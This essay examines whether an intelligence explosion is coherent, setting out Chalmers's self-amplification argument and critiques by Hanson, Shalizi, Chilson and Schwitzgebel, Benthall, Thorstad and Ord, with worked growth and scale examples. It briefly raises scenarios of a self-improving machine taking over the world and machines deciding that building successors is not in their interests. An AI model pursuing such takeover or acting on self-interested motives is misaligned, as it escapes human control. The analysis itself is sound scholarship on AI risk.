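A critic can accept that machines will keep gaining abilities and still deny that there will be an intelligence explosion, arguing that "intelligence" is only a loose name for many different abilities. An explosion requires a quantity that grows. If chess, conversation and engineering have little in common, getting better at one may not help a machine get better at the others, and it may make no sense to call one machine 10% more intelligent than another.

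### Hanson's theory of betterness

The economist Robin Hanson, another of Chalmers's commentators, made this case with a parody, *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). He imagined that someone discovers the basics of a theory of betterness and uses it to improve his health, wealth and work ethic, and to produce a better theory of betterness. After several rounds he is so much better at business, politics or war that he can take over the world, so it would seem very important that he be a nice person.

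Hanson expected readers to find this silly. "Better" mostly reflects what people want, so there is little reason to expect a powerful theory of it. Better hair and better jokes may have nothing in common except that people prefer them. But he thought people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" in almost the same way, to mean mental betterness. When we call a machine or a company intelligent, we mean it is broadly capable in ways that matter for its tasks. Making it more intelligent means improving many capabilities, and there is usually no quick way to do that. Hanson allowed one exception, for removing a handicap, as when someone too drugged to think improves at nearly everything once the drug wears off.

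In an earlier post, Hanson compared minds to cities. A city works well mostly because many interdependent details are right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce a design so good that everyone moves there. He expected minds to improve gradually for the same reason. In a later post about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he wrote that intelligence is just the name for being better at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it".

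He was arguing against the idea of a single machine that improves itself within days or weeks until it can take over the world. He accepted that the world as a whole would become more mentally capable, perhaps at an accelerating rate. In 2017 he mentioned his estimate that an economy run by AI might double every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, which many people would call an explosion even if no single machine was responsible.

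Hanson told Chalmers that the conclusion of *The Singularity* was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which would produce AI+ at best. Chalmers's premises allow decades between stages and don't require one project to get ahead of the rest of the world, so Hanson's parody is a much weaker objection to them than to the idea of a sudden takeover.

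The parody also depends on how closely intelligence resembles betterness. Different mental abilities may share mechanisms, while having better hair and telling better jokes do not. A good memory helps with chess, languages and engineering, so improving it would improve all three. A good general method of learning would help even more.

The history of AI supports this reply. The writer Scott Alexander, in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), recalls that many researchers once expected AI to progress through experts building their knowledge of language or vision into programs. Making general learning systems bigger and training them on more data worked better. The computer scientist Richard Sutton calls this the bitter lesson. Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of language processing, joked that his speech recogniser improved whenever he fired a linguist. OpenAI's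 GPT-4 outperformed the earlier GPT-2 at both mathematics and verbal reasoning, and as far as Alexander knew, OpenAI had used no insights from linguistics.

This is good evidence against Hanson's claim that it is very hard to improve many abilities at once. Engineers did so by changing the learning method, the data and the amount of computing power. But this does not show that a machine could improve itself in days. A machine that applied the bitter lesson to itself would still need more chips and data, or a better learning method than its makers had found.

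### What g measures in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which has long given psychologists another reason to suspect a shared mechanism. Alexander's example is the SAT, an American university entrance exam, on which verbal and mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.72. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean they have no linear relationship.

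At the start of the twentieth century, Charles Spearman explained such correlations by a general factor of intelligence, now known as g. He thought that a pupil's mark in English was the sum of g, a factor specific to English, and chance. If so, marks in English and mathematics should be uncorrelated among people with the same g. This was close to true in Spearman's original data, but not in larger and more varied data sets. Later psychologists added more factors and kept g as the most important one. On intelligence tests, g typically accounts for around a third of the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ.

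The statistician Cosma Shalizi criticized this reasoning in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Psychologists find g by factor analysis, which looks for the weighted combination of test scores that best accounts for the correlations between them. Shalizi pointed out that whenever all the correlations are positive, algebra guarantees a leading factor that correlates positively with every test. He had a computer generate positive correlations between five imaginary tests a thousand times. On average, the leading factor described 47% of the variance, more than g usually does on real tests.

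Positive correlations do not require a common cause either, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1914. For example, suppose people have three independent abilities, a, b and c, which all vary by the same amount. One test measures a + b, another b + c and another a + c. Any two tests share one of their two abilities, so their scores correlate at 0.5. The total score correlates at about 0.82 with each test and looks like a general factor, although no single ability contributes to all three tests.

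Shalizi ran a much larger version, with 11 tests, 1,000 simulated people and 2,766 independent abilities. Every test drew on at least 232 abilities, and only three abilities contributed to all 11. A single factor still described 48% of the variance, and the scores passed a standard check for whether one factor was enough to explain them.

Shalizi did not offer this as a serious model of the mind. Real intelligence tests fail the check that his simulated scores passed, so the model makes g look too strong. He also conceded that one underlying cause of mental performance might exist, but argued that factor analysis gives no evidence of it, just as a clock stopped at twelve gives no evidence that it is noon, even when it is.

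His criticism is mainly about causes, so g could still be useful as a summary. The total weight of a pile of rocks is a real quantity even if the rocks' weights are unrelated, and so is the total score in the three-test example. But an engineer who wanted to raise that score would have to improve a, b or c, since there is no general ability to work on. If there were thousands of abilities, improving any one of them would barely change the total, which is close to how Hanson pictures the mind.

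Shalizi also mentions a "mutualism" model by van der Maas and colleagues, in which interacting mental processes produce the correlations without a general factor. If abilities strengthen each other as they develop, a mind's improvement could reinforce itself without any single quantity driving it. An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen even if g is a myth.

Whatever their cause, the correlations describe differences between people. People have brains of the same basic design, and poor health or a good school can affect many of their abilities at once. Machines differ from each other much more. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but can't read a sentence. Alexander suggests that people, animals and artefacts that are better at SAT mathematics are generally also better at the verbal part, but a program built only to solve equations would be an exception.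 GPT-4 improved at both because its makers trained it on many kinds of text. How far a machine's abilities rise together depends partly on what its builders want it to do.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel develop this point in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They reject what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on a single scale. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, falls below humans, and superintelligence falls far above them. Predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on this model. A graph of intelligence growing exponentially needs an axis for intelligence, and if minds can't be ranked on a single scale, that axis must measure something else.

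Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that the human level, the scale's main landmark, keeps moving. People regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it. The scale also requires a way to combine a system's strengths and weaknesses into one score. Someone could list every type of task, weight each one and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but equally plausible weights would give a very different number. Leike and Hutter had proved something similar about Legg and Hutter's formula, and the problem also arises for ordinary tasks.

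Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose a nonlinear model in which intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general if it covers a wider range of goals and environments. This is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't try to add up the results, because they think each system has its own pattern of abilities, with far too many dimensions to reduce to one number without making arbitrary choices.

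They call the typical human pattern "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence may outdo every human in one area and do worse than a child in another. Even within one area, it may combine remarkable insight with errors that few people would make.

Programs that label pictures show why such an error proves little. Researchers can make these programs give the wrong label by altering a picture so slightly that people see no difference. Critics have taken this as evidence that the programs do not understand what they label, and if intelligence were a single quantity, a program that mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would indeed seem far below our level. However, Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the data that people cannot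 see. Such mistakes reveal blind spots, but humans have blind spots too, and we don't take optical illusions as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

A high score on one test is poor evidence of general ability in a machine with a strange pattern of abilities. If a person does very well on an IQ test, we can make reasonable guesses about their other abilities, because we know how these tend to go together in people. For such a machine, we would have to check the others separately. General ability can still be tested, since consistent success or failure across many different tasks would be much stronger evidence than a single result.

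The nonlinear model is a problem for Chalmers's premises because it implies that there may be no fact about exactly when a machine with a strange pattern of abilities becomes as intelligent as an average human, or more intelligent than any human. The model is less of a problem for the prediction that machines will eventually outdo people at every task that matters, since the choice of weights would then make no difference.

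Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen and expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines have a different architecture. But a difference in design does not guarantee each side an advantage. Chess programs work very differently from grandmasters and still beat them.

A machine with large gaps in its abilities could also be dangerous, for example if it could design a lethal virus but not tie a shoelace. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on Susan Schneider's criticism of the linear model. Schneider warns that people could be caught off guard if they expect AI to act just like us before it becomes superintelligent.

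### Human measures and undefined dangers

Any overall measure of intelligence requires someone to decide which abilities matter, and so far only humans have decided. Dennett worried that human-centred choices would distort the measure. According to Chalmers, this was the only concrete objection in Dennett's commentary, *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012).

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that we cannot sense electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, and we don't usually count these limits as failures of intelligence. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it a fallacy to think of intelligence as something "pure", separate from the goals and limitations of a particular kind of agent. Human learning, for example, depends on curiosity, noticing where other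 people are looking and wanting to cooperate with them.

Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure would at least capture something people care about. He added that the argument might also work with a less human-centred measure, and that Dennett had given no reason to reject any of the premises. This is a good defence of the argument's importance, because a machine that far surpassed people at the things they care about would matter to them, even if dolphins would have chosen different tests.

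But the choice of measure could affect whether the amplification premise is true. If a measure gives most of its weight to conversation and general knowledge, a machine could score much higher on it without getting better at designing machines, and the chain of successors would then stop. Chalmers needs a measure that captures both skill at design and what people care about, and a single measure may not do both.

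Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer a measure of intelligence. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they extend their comparison with a forest fire by noting that people made fire long before they understood the chemistry of combustion. Engineers can likewise build intelligent machines without being able to define intelligence. If those machines covered the Earth with their own infrastructure and gave off enough waste heat to boil the oceans, everyone would die, whether or not anyone had defined intelligence.

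Hanson agrees that the danger doesn't depend on the word "intelligence". In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon, he wrote that it hardly matters whether our descendants' greater capacities come from intelligence or raw physical power. The trouble, in his view, is that they could have more capacity than us and different values. He regarded this as an ancient conflict between generations that gets worse as change speeds up. He was also wary of the concentrated power that people would need to control the values of every future machine.

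The comparison will not reassure someone who thinks machines could have values far more alien than those of any human generation. This disagreement is about what values machines will have and how quickly they will become powerful, and a better definition of intelligence would not resolve it.

### Increase and explosion

The comparison with fire does not address growth, but Alexander tried to show that the idea of an intelligence explosion at least makes sense even if intelligence is a vague concept. He thinks of concepts as bundles of useful correlations. When he says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and many other things. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger if one boxes better and the other lifts more. In the same way, Einstein was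 more intelligent than a toddler, but it may be pointless to ask whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

"Strength" is a useful concept because arm strength is related to grip strength and to winning fights. Alexander compares the correlation of 0.72 between the two parts of the SAT with the correlation of 0.76 between grip strength in a person's two hands. Shalizi's criticism of g does not refute this argument, which requires only that abilities be correlated, not that they have a single cause.

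Alexander then describes a "strength explosion". Steroids are kept in a box with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it, and whoever opens it can take them and become stronger still. He thinks intelligence has already grown this way. People became intelligent enough to invent writing, which let them learn more from each other, and later to add iodine to their diets, which raised average IQ by a few points. In future, an AI might design better chips than people can, and those chips could run a larger AI.

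These examples show that an ability can be used to increase itself, and nobody needs a precise definition to understand them. But most of them involve only one increase. Someone who has taken the steroids needs another box to get stronger again, and may not be strong enough to open it. Adding iodine corrects a deficiency, so doubling the dose won't produce a second gain. Alexander acknowledges that his argument shows only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, and refers readers elsewhere for reasons to expect one.

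Hanson's more familiar example of improvement without an explosion is the corporation. In a 2023 interview, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he described any ordinary corporation as "a superintelligence of sorts" that can do far more than any individual and can improve itself, but does so slowly. The interviewer, Richard Hanania, suggested that a more intelligent being might improve much faster than we do, just as human societies have progressed much faster than chimpanzee societies.

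Hanson answered that some firms already have cleverer staff than others, and that investing in the firms with the cleverest staff does not beat the market. If extra intelligence were such a bargain, investors would already have bought more of it. This is a reasonable point about the kinds of intelligence that investors can buy today, but it would not cover a newly discovered way of making machines intelligent. Hanson accepted that a sudden explosion would require something like that, a much easier way of doing something really important.

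Vagueness causes another problem for forecasts of explosive growth. With a vague concept of intelligence, we may be able to say that one machine is more intelligent than another, but not by how much. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, each percentage gain is half the size of the last, so the machines' intelligence levels off. A series that gained 10% every time would grow without limit if it continued. Someone who could only rank the machines could not tell the two series apart, because in both, each machine is more intelligent than the one before.

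The ordinary concept of intelligence is too vague to test Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which is about the sizes of these gains. Strength poses the same difficulty. To say that Tyson is twice as strong as someone else, we would have to pick an exercise, such as lifting weights, and compare results. A forecaster could likewise pick a measurable ability of machines, such as designing chips, and ask whether each improvement in it leads to another at least as large.

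## The argument restated without the word "intelligence"

A forecaster who talks about chip design instead of intelligence does not have to define intelligence. Chalmers made this kind of substitution in 2010, in a section of his paper headed "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He wanted an argument that would work even if nothing deserved to be called intelligence, or if too many things did. His restatement avoids most disputes about definitions, but it needs a premise that the original could take for granted, and changing the scale used to measure ability can still make it fail.

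### Two capacities instead of one

The restatement uses two specific abilities, which Chalmers labels G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. H is an ability that people care about, such as doing science or making weapons. If people can build systems with more G than they have, and if enough extra G always brings extra H, then both will explode unless something prevents it. Programming might serve as G and some kind of reasoning as H. Chalmers thought it reasonable to expect that people can build systems that program better than people do, and that those systems will build even better programmers.

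In the original argument, intelligence played both roles. Each machine gave the next one more of it, and it made the last machine important. Once the roles are separate, a proponent no longer has to claim that programming and scientific reasoning are aspects of a single ability, but does have to show that they improve together, which Good's definition had made unnecessary.

The swap also makes Searle's objection easier to set aside, because whether a program works doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection is harder to escape, because programming is itself a bundle of skills, and a system may be quick at finding errors but poor at planning a large project. But only the programming that goes into building better programmers matters for G. That gives forecasters a good reason to choose one weighting of the skills over another, and they can test a system by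 how well it does that job.

### Tracking and the two premises

Chalmers made this precise with what he calls parameters. A parameter gives every cognitive system a positive number, and it measures a capacity if the system with more of the capacity always gets the higher number. He then defined four further ideas:

- G strictly tracks H if, whenever system a has more G than system b, H(a)/H(b) is at least G(a)/G(b). A system with twice the G must have at least twice the H.
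- G loosely tracks H if, for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H.
- G′(x) is the highest value of G in any system that x is able to create. G describes how good x is at something, and G′ describes how good a successor x could build.
- G is self-amplifying relative to x if G′(x) is greater than G(x) and G strictly tracks G′ in all systems downstream from x. A system is downstream from x if it comes from a chain of creations that starts with x and in which G always rises.

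Loose tracking is a weak condition. Suppose H rises by one point each time G increases tenfold. H then grows far more slowly than G, but G still loosely tracks it, because H eventually reaches any level. Loose tracking fails if H has a ceiling, as in noughts and crosses, where a machine can't improve on perfect play however good it becomes at programming.

The argument has two premises:

1. G is a self-amplifying parameter, relative to us.
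2. G loosely tracks H in systems downstream from us.

The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, there will be systems whose G and H far exceed human levels.

The derivation starts from the first premise, that we can create something with more G than we have. Let AI₁ be the best such system we can build, and let r be the ratio of its G to ours, which is greater than 1. AI₁ has r times our G, so by strict tracking it has at least r times our G′. Since the best system we can build is AI₁, AI₁ can build a system, AI₂, with at least r times its own G. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and its successors. After n generations, G is at least rⁿ times our own, which passes any level if n is large enough. By the second premise, H then passes any level too.

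The argument depends almost entirely on the requirement that G strictly tracks G′, which is the exact form of the proportionality thesis. Without it, the first premise would imply only that people can build one machine better than themselves.

*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to the AI researcher Toby Walsh, quotes his charge that believers in the explosion confuse the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve one's intelligence at it. The charge has some force against Good's short paragraph but less against the restatement, which gives the two abilities separate symbols and makes the link between them a premise that Walsh can reject.

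Chalmers also showed that the argument works with weaker premises. Strict tracking needs to hold for only one type of system, such as one kind of architecture, provided that systems of that type can keep building more of the same type. It can also stop holding eventually, as long as it lasts for enough generations.

### How many generations, and how long

If each generation has 1.1 times the G of the last, G will exceed 100 times our level after 49 generations. If a hundredfold gain in H required a thousandfold gain in G, it would take 73 generations.

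The result changes completely if the gains shrink. The table compares three series, all of which start with a gain of 10%.

| | Every gain is 10% | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… |
|---|---|---|---|
| G after 1 generation | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| G after 10 generations | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| G after 49 generations | 106.7 | 1.21 | 1.55 |
| Generations to a hundredfold gain | 49 | never | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |

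The middle series is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, in which the total gain levels off near 21%. Walsh used a similar series in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) to show that a system could improve itself infinitely many times and never do better than double its starting level. In the last series, the nth gain is 10% divided by n. G would eventually pass any level, but high levels would take too long for anyone to see G reach them. A critic therefore only has to show that the gains shrink quickly, not that intelligence has an upper limit.

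The number of generations also doesn't tell us how long they will take. At two years each, 49 generations take almost a century, which is too slow for the "within decades" in Chalmers's amplification premise. At a month each, they take about four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time, and argues that it has received too little attention. In some mathematical models of an explosion, capability goes to infinity by a particular date. Ord proved that, when improvement comes in separate steps, this requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. A fixed generation time rules it out, however large the gain from each step.

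Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A machine might redesign the software around itself in seconds, but a new way of training models takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while machines took over the research, settle into very fast exponential growth once they had taken over all of it, and level off later. This pattern would still count as an explosion in Good's sense.

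### Three kinds of obstacle

The restated argument can go wrong in three places, which Chalmers calls structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

A structural obstacle is anything that prevents an interesting self-amplifying capacity from existing. People might already be close to the upper limit, unable to build anything better than themselves, or able to do so only with diminishing returns. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were the most serious of these obstacles, but he found the proportionality thesis plausible because small differences between designers seem to make large differences to what they design. His example is that Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance.

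He also considered the worry that a series of small improvements might leave designers with a system that no further small change would improve, even though better designs exist. He replied that designers can recognize a promising design that is very different from their current one and switch to it directly. The history of AI gives this some support, since researchers made a large change when they gave up on hand-written rules and turned to machine learning.

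McDermott's commentary on Chalmers objected that a series of ever smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out such a series, because each machine has to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. This is correct, but the disagreement then becomes whether machines can always improve by that amount. Chalmers accepted this, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

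He had a fallback in case machines reached a limit. Even if human algorithms are close to the best possible, a machine might run much faster than a brain and exist in many copies. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Critics could deny that this being was much more intelligent than a person, but the restated argument would require them to deny that it had much more H, which is difficult.

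A correlation obstacle arises if G explodes but the capacities we care about don't increase with it. Machines might keep getting better at programming but remain poor at solving social problems or waging war. Chalmers regarded this as an open question. He suggested that a machine's programming ability need not correlate with its own H, as long as it correlates with the ability to create other systems that have H. For example, a machine that programs brilliantly but is hopeless at diplomacy might still be able to build a good diplomat. He applied the idea even to happiness, since the ability to design systems probably doesn't make the designer happy but might allow it to create happy systems.

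That answer works best for abilities that are easy to test. A programmer can compare chess programs by having them play each other, but it is much harder to find out whether a new system has better judgement about foreign policy. Ord similarly argues that much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. Machines could then use computing power ever more efficiently and still not surpass people at everything.

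Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters that Chalmers attached to every premise. They include wars, bans, energy shortages, and machines deciding that creating successors is not in their interests. Chalmers thought that obstacles of motivation were the most likely to prevent an explosion. When he raised the subject at the US Military Academy at West Point, cadets and staff agreed that the military would not try to stop the research, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

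This last kind of obstacle does not depend on which theory of intelligence is correct. A ban on building more capable machines works equally well whether or not the machines have minds, and whether they have a single general ability or thousands of separate ones.

### The superteacher

When Chalmers discussed the argument in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience said that what is true of designing machines might also be true of teaching people. Chalmers turned the remark into what he called an analogue, or perhaps a parody, of Good's argument. In this version, a superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass the teaching of any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers. There would then be a "teaching explosion", and "the results of current education would be left far behind".

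The parody about teaching has the same form as Good's paragraph and is obviously unconvincing, so the form alone can't make an intelligence explosion plausible. Hanson uses his parody about betterness to criticize a different weakness, the vagueness of the word. Teaching is a fairly definite skill, but the argument about it still fails.

Chalmers suggested two reasons why the argument fails for teaching ability. First, nobody knows how to produce a superteacher, since the usual ways of training teachers produce ordinary ones. Second, the proportionality thesis looks false for teaching. If one teacher is 10% better than another, her pupils won't necessarily be 10% better at teaching than his, and the capacity of the human brain probably limits how good teachers can become anyway.

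People who expect an intelligence explosion therefore need to explain why AI design is different from teaching, and they can point to some differences. A teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has, while an engineer can give a machine more memory or a different way of learning. Each new teacher has to start again from childhood, while engineers can copy everything one machine has learned to another in minutes. Generations of machines are also much shorter than generations of teachers. These differences are reasons to think that G could amplify itself for longer in machines than in teachers, but they don't show that it would do so for 49 generations.

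### What a change of scale does

All the figures so far depend on our knowing how to put numbers on G. Chalmers's definition of measuring a capacity requires only that the better system get the higher number, though he added that one might also want the size of the numbers to mean something. Without that further requirement, very different scales measure the same capacity equally well.

Suppose G is 1 for us and rises by 10% in every generation. Let L = 1 + ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. L is also 1 for us, and it ranks all the machines in the same order as G does, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm.

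| Generation | G | Gain in G | L | Gain in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (us) | 1.00 | | 1.000 | |
| 1 | 1.10 | 10% | 1.095 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 10% | 1.191 | 8.7% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 10% | 1.286 | 8.0% |
| 49 | 106.7 | 10% | 5.670 | 1.7% |

L does not strictly track L′. AI₁ has 1.095 times our L, so strict tracking would require it to have at least 1.095 times our L′. But the best system we can build has an L of 1.095 and the best that AI₁ can build has an L of 1.191, which is only 1.087 times as much. The first premise is therefore true if we measure programming ability by G and false if we measure it by L, although the machines and what they do are the same. Chalmers conceded that a rescaled measure can make the argument fail, and this is an example.

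Some descriptions of the machines depend on the scale. "A hundred times as capable as us" describes the 49th generation on G, but on L it describes no machine before the 1,039th. Growth that is exponential on G is steady on L, where each generation adds the same 0.095 points. Whether returns are diminishing also depends on the scale.

Chalmers defines superintelligence as being at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, but "as far above" could mean the same difference or the same ratio. Suppose a mouse scores 0.01 on some scale, the most intelligent human scores 1, and each generation of AI scores 10% higher than the last, starting from the human's score. If Chalmers means the same difference, a superintelligence needs a score of 1.99, which takes eight generations. If he means the same ratio, it needs a score of 100, which takes 49.

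Other facts about the machines stay the same under any rescaling that keeps the order:

- Which of two systems surpasses the other. If AI₅ is a better programmer than AI₄ on G, it is better on L as well.
- When a machine first crosses a stated threshold, provided that a task or a known system defines the threshold. Suppose that only a machine with a G above 100 could redesign a chip factory unaided. The corresponding value of L is about 5.6, and on either scale the 49th generation is the first to pass.
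- How many generations and how many years that takes.

A forecaster can therefore state the main question without percentages. It is whether the series of machines will ever cross the threshold we care about and, if so, how soon. A ranking can answer this once it includes fixed landmarks. For example, if the landmark is a system with a G of 2, the series that gains 10% every time overtakes it in the eighth generation, while the series whose gains halve never does.

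Ord noted that many changes of scale also preserve whether growth is unlimited. He calls two measures similar if growth without limit on either implies growth without limit on the other. G and L are similar, so if growth goes to infinity by a certain date on one, it does on the other too. The measure 2 − 1/G is not similar to them. It also starts at 1 for humans and keeps the order, but it never reaches 2, so no machine can be twice as capable as a human on this scale.

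His own example is reliability. As a machine makes fewer mistakes, the average time between failures may go to infinity, while the share of tasks it gets right only rises to 100%. A machine that always gets a certain kind of task right is not mysterious. An infinite score can therefore result from the choice of measure, and a machine with such a score might still be worse than a person at tasks outside the test.

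Chalmers's remedy was to allow only measures that fit our ordinary judgements of intelligence, but we are much surer about which of two systems is more intelligent than about how much more intelligent it is. It is better to choose a measure whose numbers have some further use. If one machine does research twice as fast as another, it will finish a given project in half the time, and a forecaster can use that to predict when the next machine will arrive.

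### Benthall on the abilities that matter

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) narrows the argument to show that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers many domains, but Benthall argues that an explosion requires only those that concern improving intelligence, so we can examine how hard it is to get better at those few tasks.

Benthall began with Bostrom's model, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists improvement). Suppose that a system puts its own intelligence I to work on itself, so that the effort equals I. If recalcitrance stays at 1, the growth rate is proportional to I, and growth is exponential. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, recalcitrance may rise with I. If it also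 equals I, the two cancel and the growth rate is always 1. Intelligence then grows linearly, and Benthall concluded that there would be no explosion and much less risk of catastrophe.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on the scale. If I rises by one point a month, 2^I doubles every month, though both numbers describe the same machine. Benthall himself remarked that Bostrom gave no units for any of these quantities. Without units, we can't tell whether one point a month is a slow improvement or enough to surpass every human researcher by the end of the year.

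His other argument doesn't have this problem, because it concerns a particular task. Improving at almost anything involves making better predictions, so if prediction is hard to improve, there will be no explosion that a machine brings about on its own. He considered an agent that starts with some beliefs and revises them by the rules of probability as data comes in. Such an agent could become better at predicting in four ways:

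- It could calculate more accurately, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them before seeing any data.
- It could get better data, but for this it has to interact with the world.

Benthall concluded that a machine can't get far by rewriting its own code and will mostly need more hardware and data. That may well be true of a machine cut off from the outside world, but few people who expect an explosion have such a machine in mind. One that could buy computers, run experiments and read the internet could get both. The limits on calculation he describes would apply even to an ideal reasoner, and he doesn't estimate how far below them real machines are. His point about starting beliefs applies to an agent that has every hypothesis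 from the outset. A scientist can come up with a new hypothesis by thinking harder about old data, and a machine might too.

He acknowledged that his argument was not decisive, but its method is still good. Anyone who suspects that improvement will be hard can name the task where they expect the difficulty, and others can check.

### Thorstad on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He doubted only that intelligence would then grow as quickly, and for as long, as an explosion requires. He noted that it may be possible to restate the argument without general intelligence, as Chalmers did. His doubts apply to that version too, since they are about growth.

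Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that there are good reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s, it led to less than one. Computer hardware kept improving between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of hardware research fell eighteenfold, so firms had to spend far more to keep pace. Thorstad used the hardware figures against Bostrom, who had imagined roughly constant effort doubling a system's capacity every 18 months and had said this would roughly match the historical record.

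Bottlenecks are another reason. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process will never run more than ten times faster. Resources and the laws of physics set limits too. Thorstad warns against extending a curve too far, citing a 1960 model that predicted the world's population would become infinite by 2026. More recent projections have it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

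Thorstad also criticised the example of Turing. A single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, can't show that returns will persist over many rounds of improvement. The example also confuses intelligence with the ability to design computers, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design one. Talking only about design ability would remove this confusion, but the example would still fail. As Thorstad points out, it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, so they provide no evidence about whether G passes from one generation to the next.

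The best reply is that research has diminishing returns. These slow progress if the number of researchers stays the same, but here each improvement also increases the amount of research that gets done. Suppose that machines do all the research, that the first doubling of their efficiency takes 12 months, and that each later doubling needs 50% more work than the one before. After the first doubling the machines work twice as fast, so the second takes only 9 months. The third takes less than 7. Progress speeds up even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If each doubling needed three times as much work as the last, progress would slow down, with the second doubling taking 18 months and the third 27.

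Ord describes economic models that work this way, and says they really predict an explosion of labour or efficiency. The models leave out any gain in intelligence, so someone could accept them and still hold that the machines never became more intelligent. He adds the usual caution that generation time limits how short the doublings can get. In the example, if the doublings could keep getting shorter forever, they would all be over within 48 months. If no doubling could take less than a month, the first nine would take about 44 months, followed by one a month until something else ran out.

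The fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't settle the matter, because it has to be compared with how much research the better machines can do, and people disagree about that as well. Tom Davidson and a co-author replied to Thorstad and other sceptics in *rebooting the singularity*, where they assume by default that doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. A commenter objected that the copies would all have the same ideas and blind spots. The co-author answered by imagining a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher at a leading lab. The copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, while a lab that kept hiring people would have to settle for less and less talented ones. The commenter accepted this for a couple of copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory". Both could be right, since extra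 copies might help a great deal at first and much less later.

Another of Thorstad's arguments depends on the scale used to measure performance. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues which found that exponential increases in computing power had led to only linear gains in performance, for example in the Elo ratings used to rank chess and Go players. He invites his opponents to name a measure that has risen exponentially. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so, as Ord explains, the same steady progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a player of fixed strength. A gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, and a gain of 800 multiplies them by a hundred.

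This shows only that Elo ratings can't rule out that chess programs have become exponentially more intelligent, not that they have. Thorstad's argument is stronger when he applies the same demand to his opponents. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. He argues that anyone who says computers became 33 million times more intelligent needs to explain what that means and why it should lead to a proportionate gain in the ability to design better computers.

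Evidence of self-improvement over a few generations wouldn't meet that demand either. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, warns that such gains need not lead to sustained acceleration, and that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner.

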